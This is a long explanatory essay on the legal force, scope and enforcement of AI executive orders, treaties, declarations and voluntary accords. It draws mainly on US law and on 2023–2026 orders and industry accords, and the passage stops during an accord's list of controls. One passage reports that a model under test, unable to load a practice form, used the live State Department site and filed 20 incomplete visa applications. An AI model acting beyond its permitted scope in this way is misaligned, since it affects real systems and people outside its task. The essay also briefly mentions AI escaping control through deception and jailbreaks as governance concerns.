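# Executive orders, treaties and moratorium proposals on AI: legal force, scope and enforcement compared

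## What each instrument is in law and how they can be compared

Governments have several instruments for steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A head of government can instruct officials by executive order, a legislature can pass a statute, and states can conclude a treaty with one another. Political declarations, which are joint statements by states, and voluntary accords, which are sets of promises that companies make to or with a government, create no legal duty. Some researchers and campaigners also call for a moratorium, a temporary halt to work on the most advanced systems. US law is especially important because three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American companies.

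| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president or other head of government | Executive officials; private parties only where a statute or the constitution gives the president power over them | The same president or a later one; the courts; the legislature, if it lent the power |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its terms, companies included | A later statute; the courts, if it is unconstitutional |
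| Treaty | Two or more states | The states that consent to it | All the parties together; one party for itself, if the terms allow |
| Political declaration | Two or more states | Nobody in law | Any state that joined it, at any time |
| Voluntary accord | Companies, with or without a government partner | Nobody in law | Any company that joined it, at any time |

### Executive orders and statutes

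The US Constitution never mentions executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. Lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated. Orders that rely on the Constitution alone tend to concern the military or foreign relations. The usual example is Harry Truman's 1948 order desegregating the armed forces. Most domestic orders get their authority from a statute.

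An executive order can reach a private company by drawing on power that a statute gives the president. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require firms to put national defense contracts first, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 Donald Trump invoked it in an order telling the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry processors running through the pandemic. Without such a statute, a domestic order is mostly an instruction to the president's own staff, and sometimes only to some of them. Joe Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), excludes the independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency".

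A statute needs no legal authority beyond the Constitution. Congress can create a new duty for AI companies, punish violations with fines or prison terms, and set up an agency to enforce it. State legislatures can do much the same within their borders, unless federal law displaces (preempts) theirs.

### How courts judge a president who acts alone

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on a concurring one by Justice Robert Jackson, which Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* reprints in shortened form. Jackson held that presidential powers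 "are not fixed but fluctuate" with the position of Congress, and he grouped the cases in three:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His authority is at its maximum, because he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate, and anyone who challenges him carries a heavy burden.
2. The president acts where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. He has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority. Jackson expected events to settle such cases more than legal theory.
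3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is "at its lowest ebb", since he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress holds over the matter.

Truman's lawyers conceded that Congress had not authorized the seizure. They could not argue that Congress had been silent either, because it had already set out three other procedures for taking over private property, and Truman had used none of them. He was therefore acting against the will of Congress, where a president's power is weakest, and he lost.

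Jackson himself admitted that his scheme was a simplification. In 1981 the Court described presidential actions as points along a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition. Over time, silence from Congress can also come to count as something like consent. Richards cites *Midwest Oil* (1915), in which the Court upheld a president's power to reserve public land partly because Congress had let at least 252 earlier orders stand. AI is too recent a subject to have a similar record.

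Even when a president cites a statute, it may not grant the power he claims. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They split evenly over the major questions doctrine, under which an action of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues applied the doctrine, while Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. An order that halted AI training across the country under an old, general statute would face the same challenge, and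 it might well fail even before judges who do not apply the doctrine.

### What a treaty demands of a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is itself a treaty that sets out the rules for treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, and so are many agreements called "protocols" or "pacts". An agreement between a government and a company doesn't meet the definition.

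A state becomes a party to a treaty only by consenting. Articles 11 to 15 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow it to consent by signature, ratification, accession or any other means the negotiators agree on. Signature is enough only if the negotiators intended it to be. If they also require ratification, the state must ratify after signing before the treaty can bind it. The treaty must also have entered into force, usually on a date or after a number of ratifications set in its text.

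The gap between the two steps can last for years. During that time, Article 18 requires a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that had signed a treaty capping the size of AI training runs, for example, would not yet have to stay under the cap. But if it used the interval for a crash program of the kind the cap was meant to prevent, the other signatories could accuse it of breaching Article 18, though the article sets no threshold for a breach.

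Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. A treaty does not bind states that have not consented to it (Article 34), so an AI treaty without China or the United States would place no obligations on the absent country.

A state may leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties. If the text has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only where the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Article 60 mostly deals with breach by releasing the other parties from their obligations. When one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. With more parties, the others must normally act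 unanimously, but if the treaty is one in which a party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party", any of the others may suspend its own performance. A mutual limit on AI would probably fit that description, since each state would be holding back on the assumption that the others were too.

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. US courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat most of it as customary international law, meaning rules that states follow consistently out of a sense of legal obligation (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, another Congressional Research Service guide). The Senate has been less willing to do so.

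### How the United States joins an international agreement

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than the Vienna Convention does. They mean an agreement made with the Senate's advice and consent, which is only one of the main ways the United States makes international agreements.

When an agreement goes through the Senate, the president's negotiators sign it, two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, and the president then ratifies it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify.

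Alternatively, both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, before or after the president negotiates it. Lawyers call the result a congressional-executive agreement. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this form.

Finally, the president can make an agreement alone, on the strength of his own constitutional powers, as Richard Nixon did with the 1973 Vietnam peace agreement. If Congress objected to such an agreement, a court might well turn to Jackson's three categories. (A president can also make an agreement under the authority of an earlier treaty.)

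Mulligan reports estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements have bypassed the Senate treaty process, which is now the exception. It is less clear whether an agreement limiting AI could do the same. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, the prevailing view is that Congress can approve by legislation anything that could have been a treaty. No court has confirmed this. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sought a ruling, a federal appeals court declined to decide, calling the matter a political question.

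Arms control is a special case because a 1961 US statute generally bars the executive branch from committing the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation. A president therefore could not agree with Beijing to cap military AI on executive authority alone. It is much less clear whether a general-purpose model counts as an armament.

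Joining an agreement also does not make it enforceable in US courts. Many treaty provisions are non-self-executing, which means that they bind the United States internationally, but US courts will not apply them until Congress passes a statute to implement them. Lower courts have suggested that criminal penalties always need such a statute. So even if 67 senators approved a treaty capping training runs, prosecutors probably could not charge anyone with exceeding the cap until both houses had passed legislation. Congress could also pass a conflicting statute later. US courts would follow that statute, but the United States would still be bound by the treaty under international law and would be in breach of it.

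### Declarations and accords

A political declaration can contain broad commitments without creating a legal duty. In the 1975 Helsinki Accords, for example, 35 states made commitments on borders, human rights and other matters. Mulligan says such texts carry moral and political weight. The US executive branch claims the right to make them without Congress, and a president who can enter one without congressional approval can also withdraw without it. Since 2023, US law has required the State Department to report significant ones to Congress, except those that rest on defense or intelligence powers.

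Voluntary accords are even less binding, since the promises come from companies. An executive order can include one alongside binding instructions to federal agencies. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, requires agencies to set up a framework under which AI developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Companies can decline to take part, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch.

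### Why a moratorium is not a legal form

"Moratorium" describes a measure's purpose and, loosely, its duration. The term has no legal force of its own. For example, the rule "no developer shall train a model larger than today's largest before 2029" would bind every company under US jurisdiction if it were in a federal statute. In a treaty, it would bind governments, which would then have to restrain their companies. In a voluntary accord, it would be a promise that a company could drop. In an executive order, its force would depend on the statute or constitutional power the president could find to support it.

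The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent of sorts for a temporary limit that is not a treaty in the American sense. The agreement, part of the talks known as SALT I, limited strategic offensive weapons and was to run for five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent replacement. It took effect for the United States as a congressional-executive agreement.

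Any limit on AI must also define what it covers. Most proposals aim at frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Because that level moves, lawmakers often use a number as a stand-in, usually training compute, which is the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the common type of language model, this is, as a rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would thus take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which suits a preventive law. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. The alternative is to test what a model can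 do. *美发布新版人工智能行政令* (王, 2026), an article in China's defense press, reports that the June order takes this approach, using classified benchmarks of hacking ability to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The drawback is that a model must be trained before it can be tested.

### Five tests

Instruments this different need common measures, and five will do most of the work.

*Legal force* is whether anyone owes a legal duty under the instrument, and to whom. Treaties and statutes both create legal duties, but under a treaty states owe those duties to each other.

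*Scope* is the range of people, places and systems an instrument applies to. A statute with heavy penalties may have a narrow scope if it does not apply abroad or if its definition of covered systems leaves out the models that matter.

*Speed* is the time from the decision to act until the rule applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes executive orders as among the most expedient tools a new president has. Treaties can take much longer. The Vienna Convention took more than ten years to enter into force, and the United States did not ratify the 1948 Genocide Convention until 1988.

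*Durability* is how well the rule survives when its makers change their minds or a new government takes office. An executive order stays in force after a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke it with a signature. Richards follows one order through four presidencies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that workers need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

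*Enforcement* covers who would notice a breach and what they could do about it. Under a statute, an inspector may find the breach, and the penalty may be a fine. Under a treaty, the enforcer is often another government, which can protest, retaliate lawfully or stop performing its own obligations. Breaching an accord may bring only bad publicity. All of these depend on someone being able to detect the breach, which for AI is partly a technical problem.

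## The case for governing by executive order

Joe Biden and Donald Trump took opposite approaches to regulating AI, but both relied on executive orders. Biden's order of October 2023 required the developers of the largest models to report to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets developers show the government their most capable models before anyone else outside the company gets them. Most of the evidence on how executive orders work for AI comes from these two orders and what agencies did with them.

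### Why a president would choose an order

The main argument is speed. Trump's June order gave agencies 60 days to design a way of vetting new models, and the White House reported that they met the deadline. Congress is slower even when it is trying to act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. They rate the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, as the strongest. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the bill on the day they wrote, December 4, 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028. Developers will probably have released several generations of models by then.

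Orders are also easy to revise. Biden's order set numerical thresholds for the models it covered, then required the Secretary of Commerce to replace them and keep the replacements up to date. A statute can delegate the same task, but a majority in Congress has to agree first, and legislators who distrust an agency tend to write the numbers into the law.

The need for secrecy is another argument for executive orders. Some of the people who know most about what an AI model could do to American computer networks work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects military systems. The president can order them to start testing models. Their test questions have to stay classified because a published set would show adversaries which weaknesses the agency worries about, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Congress could order the same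 tests by statute but hasn't.

The most practical argument for an executive order is that it needs only the president's signature, not votes in Congress. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. An order is also easy to undo, which can be an advantage when regulators understand a technology poorly, because the president can drop a rule as soon as it turns out to be wrong.

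### Executive Order 14110: a duty to report

Most of Biden's order assigned work to federal agencies, such as guidelines, risk assessments and hiring plans, but Section 4.2 also reached private companies. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data, usable for many purposes, and good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or easily modified to be. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards.

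Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how well the weights were guarded, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Until Commerce defined other criteria, the order's duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would cross the general threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

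Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines shared a data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for training runs, in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs achieve much less than the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have had a list of nearly everyone in the country who could do a reportable run in a reasonable time, whether or not they had announced one.

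Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, citing the need to "ensure and verify the continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense. He was claiming that Congress had already authorized the reports. Critics thought this an odd use of a statute about wartime supply, but no court ruled on it. In a separate clause, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. For that, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which was later found not to authorize Trump's tariffs.

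All of this was about information. No company needed permission to train a model, and one that reported honestly could train whatever it liked.

### What the agencies finished, and what survived

Agencies face no fine for ignoring an executive order, and whether they comply depends mostly on how closely the White House is watching. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reviewed the AI requirements in two executive orders from Trump's first term and a related 2020 statute. From public records, they could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. Agencies may have carried out some of the others without leaving a public record, though several of the requirements were to publish something.

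Biden's order did better. In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. NIST, the federal standards institute, published its guidance on generative AI in July. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked, which were due by March 2024. Those were fairly easy tasks, such as convening a council or naming officials. Still, short deadlines and repeated White House progress reports seem to have helped.

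Turning instructions into regulations was the slow part. Commerce proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. It proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports on large models that September, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Neither rule was final when Trump took office.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Three days later, he issued another order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023).

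The compulsory reports ended with the order because nothing else required them. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in time, the new administration would normally have needed another round of public notice and comment to repeal it. That process is a modest barrier, but it takes months and gives opponents something to challenge in court.

Other parts no longer depended on the order. NIST's guidance remained available. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up inside NIST to carry out much of the order's testing work, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would give CAISI the power to limit how fast a company's models may improve. The budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI in April 2025, but agencies kept their chief AI officers and their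 public lists of AI uses. California's 2025 statute on frontier models uses the order's 10²⁶ threshold to define them.

### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and then deals almost entirely with hacking.

Section 2, on defense, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and others 30 days to prioritize protecting federal networks. It also directed the Treasury, working with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

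Section 3(a) requires agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is above the threshold without learning exactly what the threshold is.

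Under clause (b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days (90 in a May draft) before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it can help choose. The general public gets the model after this limited release. The sequence makes sense for hacking in particular, because a bank or power company with a few weeks' head start on a model that finds software flaws can patch its systems before criminals have the same tool.

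Clause (c), the one opponents of regulation cared about, says that section 3 gives no authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" covering new models. Lawyers would read this narrowly. It stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority to require a license, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating such a requirement, or Trump from signing a different order if he found a statute to support it.

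Section 4 makes it a priority for the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. This was already a crime under statutes on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, so the section changes what prosecutors work on without changing the law.

Under clause 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or any other person. Most modern orders include the same sentence. If the NSA kept a model for 45 days or let a rival see it, the developer might have a claim under a contract or a trade secrets law, but not under the order. A citizen who thought the benchmark far too lenient would have no claim under it either.

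| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations of training compute | Cyber capability above a classified level |
| Risks in view | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Must report on training, security and tests | May give access for up to 30 days |
| Statute cited for the duty | Defense Production Act | None, since there is no duty |
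| Right to block a release | No | No |
| Position in December 2026 | Revoked | In force |

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. An official confirmed this on August 3 and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

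After that meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. That exemption is hard to reconcile with a threshold based on capability. If a cheap open model were good enough at hacking to cross the threshold, its developer couldn't recall it after release, which is a reason to examine it earlier. Perhaps officials doubted that any such model was close, or didn't want to burden small developers, but it is hard to say without the text.

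Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, expected the process to influence how companies develop and use advanced AI even while many details stayed confidential. By September, the secrecy had produced an unusual coalition of left and right that wanted the framework published, as Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Only big companies had read the rules, and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A day after Stan's article, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the text was still not public.

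The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

The agencies delivered on time, which does not happen under many executive orders. But the argument from classified expertise looks weaker now than it did in June. There are good reasons to hide the benchmark questions, though it is much harder to see why the procedure must also be secret, including who applies, on what timetable, and what happens to a model while the government has it.

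### The naming order and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order illustrates what a president can and can't do alone. Trump could immediately change the term used throughout the executive branch, but not the definition in the United States Code, so the order applies the existing statutory definition of AI to the new name for now. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to send Congress proposed wording for a new definition, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

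Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4, days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and its job is to coordinate federal policy and talk to companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

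The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* on the day of the announcement. The Force itself cannot fine anyone or issue a regulation, but its members bring the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue a company that deceives its customers.

The Force's first case came within a week. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Force responded by saying developers must immediately disclose such incidents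 and move quickly to repair any harm. The Force had no legal powers to enforce this, and Anthropic had already reported the episode itself.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, ending on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will be broader than the June order, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The members also put Michael in charge of a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They did not discuss any new laws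 or rules. The following day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

The most concrete result came on December 3, when the Force's leaders and company executives agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The task force got these commitments from six of the most important companies in the field two months after it was created, which is quick. It is too early to know whether the companies will meet the deadlines or how independent the auditors will be of the firms that pay them.

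### Do orders bind anyone but officials?

Critics point out that executive orders mostly instruct the government's own staff. AGORA classifies even Biden's order, the more demanding of the two, as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also works through federal officials. A company that released a covered frontier model without telling the NSA would not violate the June order.

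One reply is that Trump chose not to bind companies. Biden's reporting duty did bind them, because he tied it to a statute, the Defense Production Act. Trump could have tried the same, but instead included a clause to reassure the industry that he wouldn't. Still, an order can bind companies only as far as existing statutes allow, and a general duty to stop training would be far harder to base on the Defense Production Act than a modest duty to report.

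Another reply is that companies do what the White House wants anyway. The government buys a great deal of software, controls exports and can investigate companies. It also has things that developers need, such as the NSA's view of what their models can do. In October the leaders of the Force told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and by December six of the companies had accepted deadlines. Conner's phrase about de facto licensing describes this kind of influence. Hashim and colleagues similarly argue that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

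If they are right, orders are stronger than their text suggests, and clause 3(c) describes the law but not the practice. But that should worry people on both sides. A statutory license would normally come with published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. An informal one has none of these, and clause 5(c) prevents anyone from using the order to obtain them in court. A large company with a Washington office can find out what officials want. A start-up can't, and neither can the public, who would like to know whether a model passed. Informal pressure also works only while companies want the president's goodwill, and they would have the most reason to defy him when a release was worth the most money.

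### Do orders die with the president who signed them?

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and the part with legal force had almost no lasting effect. Trump's June order could also be revoked after January 2029, or sooner if he changes his mind. Rules that can be revoked this easily are hard for companies to plan around, and a company that dislikes them will be tempted to wait until they are gone.

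The usual answer is that many orders outlast the presidents who issued them. No later president reversed Truman's desegregation of the armed forces. By contrast, the next three presidents in turn revoked, reinstated and revoked George H. W. Bush's requirement that contractors post a union notice. An order's survival seems to depend on whether the next president's supporters want it gone, and on AI that can change. Trump campaigned against Biden's order, revoked it, and within 17 months had the NSA testing models for dangerous capabilities. A successor of either party might well keep that testing, since the threat of AI-enabled hacking isn't partisan. Compulsory duties on companies are more likely to be revoked, because the companies have lobbyists to oppose them.

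An order can also have a lasting effect by creating something that others adopt. CAISI and the 10²⁶ threshold both survived this way, though nobody planned it. The threshold is a slightly awkward example because it was provisional in Biden's order and is now in a statute, which is harder to amend than an order.

Defenders of executive orders also tend to overlook how long it takes to make an order's requirements durable. The regulation that might have protected the 2023 order's reporting duty was still unfinished more than 14 months after the order was signed. Orders lose much of their speed advantage over statutes if the goal is to bind companies in a way the next president can't cancel with a signature.

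The best defense of executive orders is probably that they can fill the gap until a statute takes effect. If Congress passed something like the SAFE AI Act in 2027, most of it would come into force in 2028 or 2029. The June order already covers part of that gap, and by then the NSA will have had two or three years of practice testing models, which the statute's evaluators could draw on. This defense assumes that Congress eventually acts, but an order can also give legislators an excuse not to, by letting them feel that someone is already dealing with the problem.

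## The case for voluntary accords and political declarations

Much of a president's influence over AI companies depends on their willingness to cooperate, and voluntary accords depend on it entirely. Since 2023, AI developers have made four main sets of promises to governments: to Joe Biden's White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, to the US Commerce Department in May 2026, and to Donald Trump that September. Over the same years, states have issued political declarations on AI at a series of summits and at the United Nations, but neither these declarations nor the companies' promises create legal duties.

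Supporters argue that soft commitments come quickly, attract states and companies that would refuse binding ones, and can grow into law. In October 2023, a few days before hosting the first of the summits, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the UK would not rush to regulate because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Trump administration makes a more commercial argument. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

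Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out the general argument for soft commitments in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). A state that binds itself gives up some freedom of action and risks being stuck with a bad rule, so it bargains hard over the wording. A soft commitment puts less at risk, so states agree to it sooner and can see how the rule works before deciding whether to make it binding. The argument is strongest when the subject is new and the parties distrust each other, as is the case with AI.

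### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies attack their models before release, to share information about risks, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, to publish what their models could and couldn't do, to study risks to society, and to build AI to help with problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

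Several of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, so those commitments added no obligations for products the companies were already selling. The companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. That happened in part within about three months, when Biden's executive order required developers to report their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights. Supporters could cite this as a voluntary promise that became a duty, though the duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

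The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went much further on paper than the previous promises. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. No statute could cover all the signers, which came from the United States, Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below those thresholds.

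That last promise is a conditional moratorium in the form of a voluntary accord. Each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Still, no government had written such a rule into law at the time, and both US and Chinese companies made the promise.

### Letting officials test the models

The May 2026 agreements cover government access to AI models rather than company conduct. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under Biden. CAISI's staff look for national security risks, especially cyberattacks and other misuse. They don't block releases, but their findings could affect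 how and when a company launches a model.

This kind of promise avoids the worst problem with the earlier ones because someone other than the developer does the testing. An accord like this can also prepare the way for something more formal. Less than a month later, Trump ordered agencies to design the voluntary framework under which the National Security Agency now decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Designing it in 60 days would have been harder if the largest developers had not already agreed in principle to hand over their models.

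The drawback has been secrecy. In a September 9 letter to Trump, AI policy advocates objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A nonbinding commitment can set an example for other companies only if they can read it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the newest accord on September 29, 2026, the same day as his order renaming AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before, where Zuckerberg began thinking about a pact. He then drafted it himself,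 according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord fits on one page. Its heading is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through it nearly clause by clause. Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

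1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
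3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

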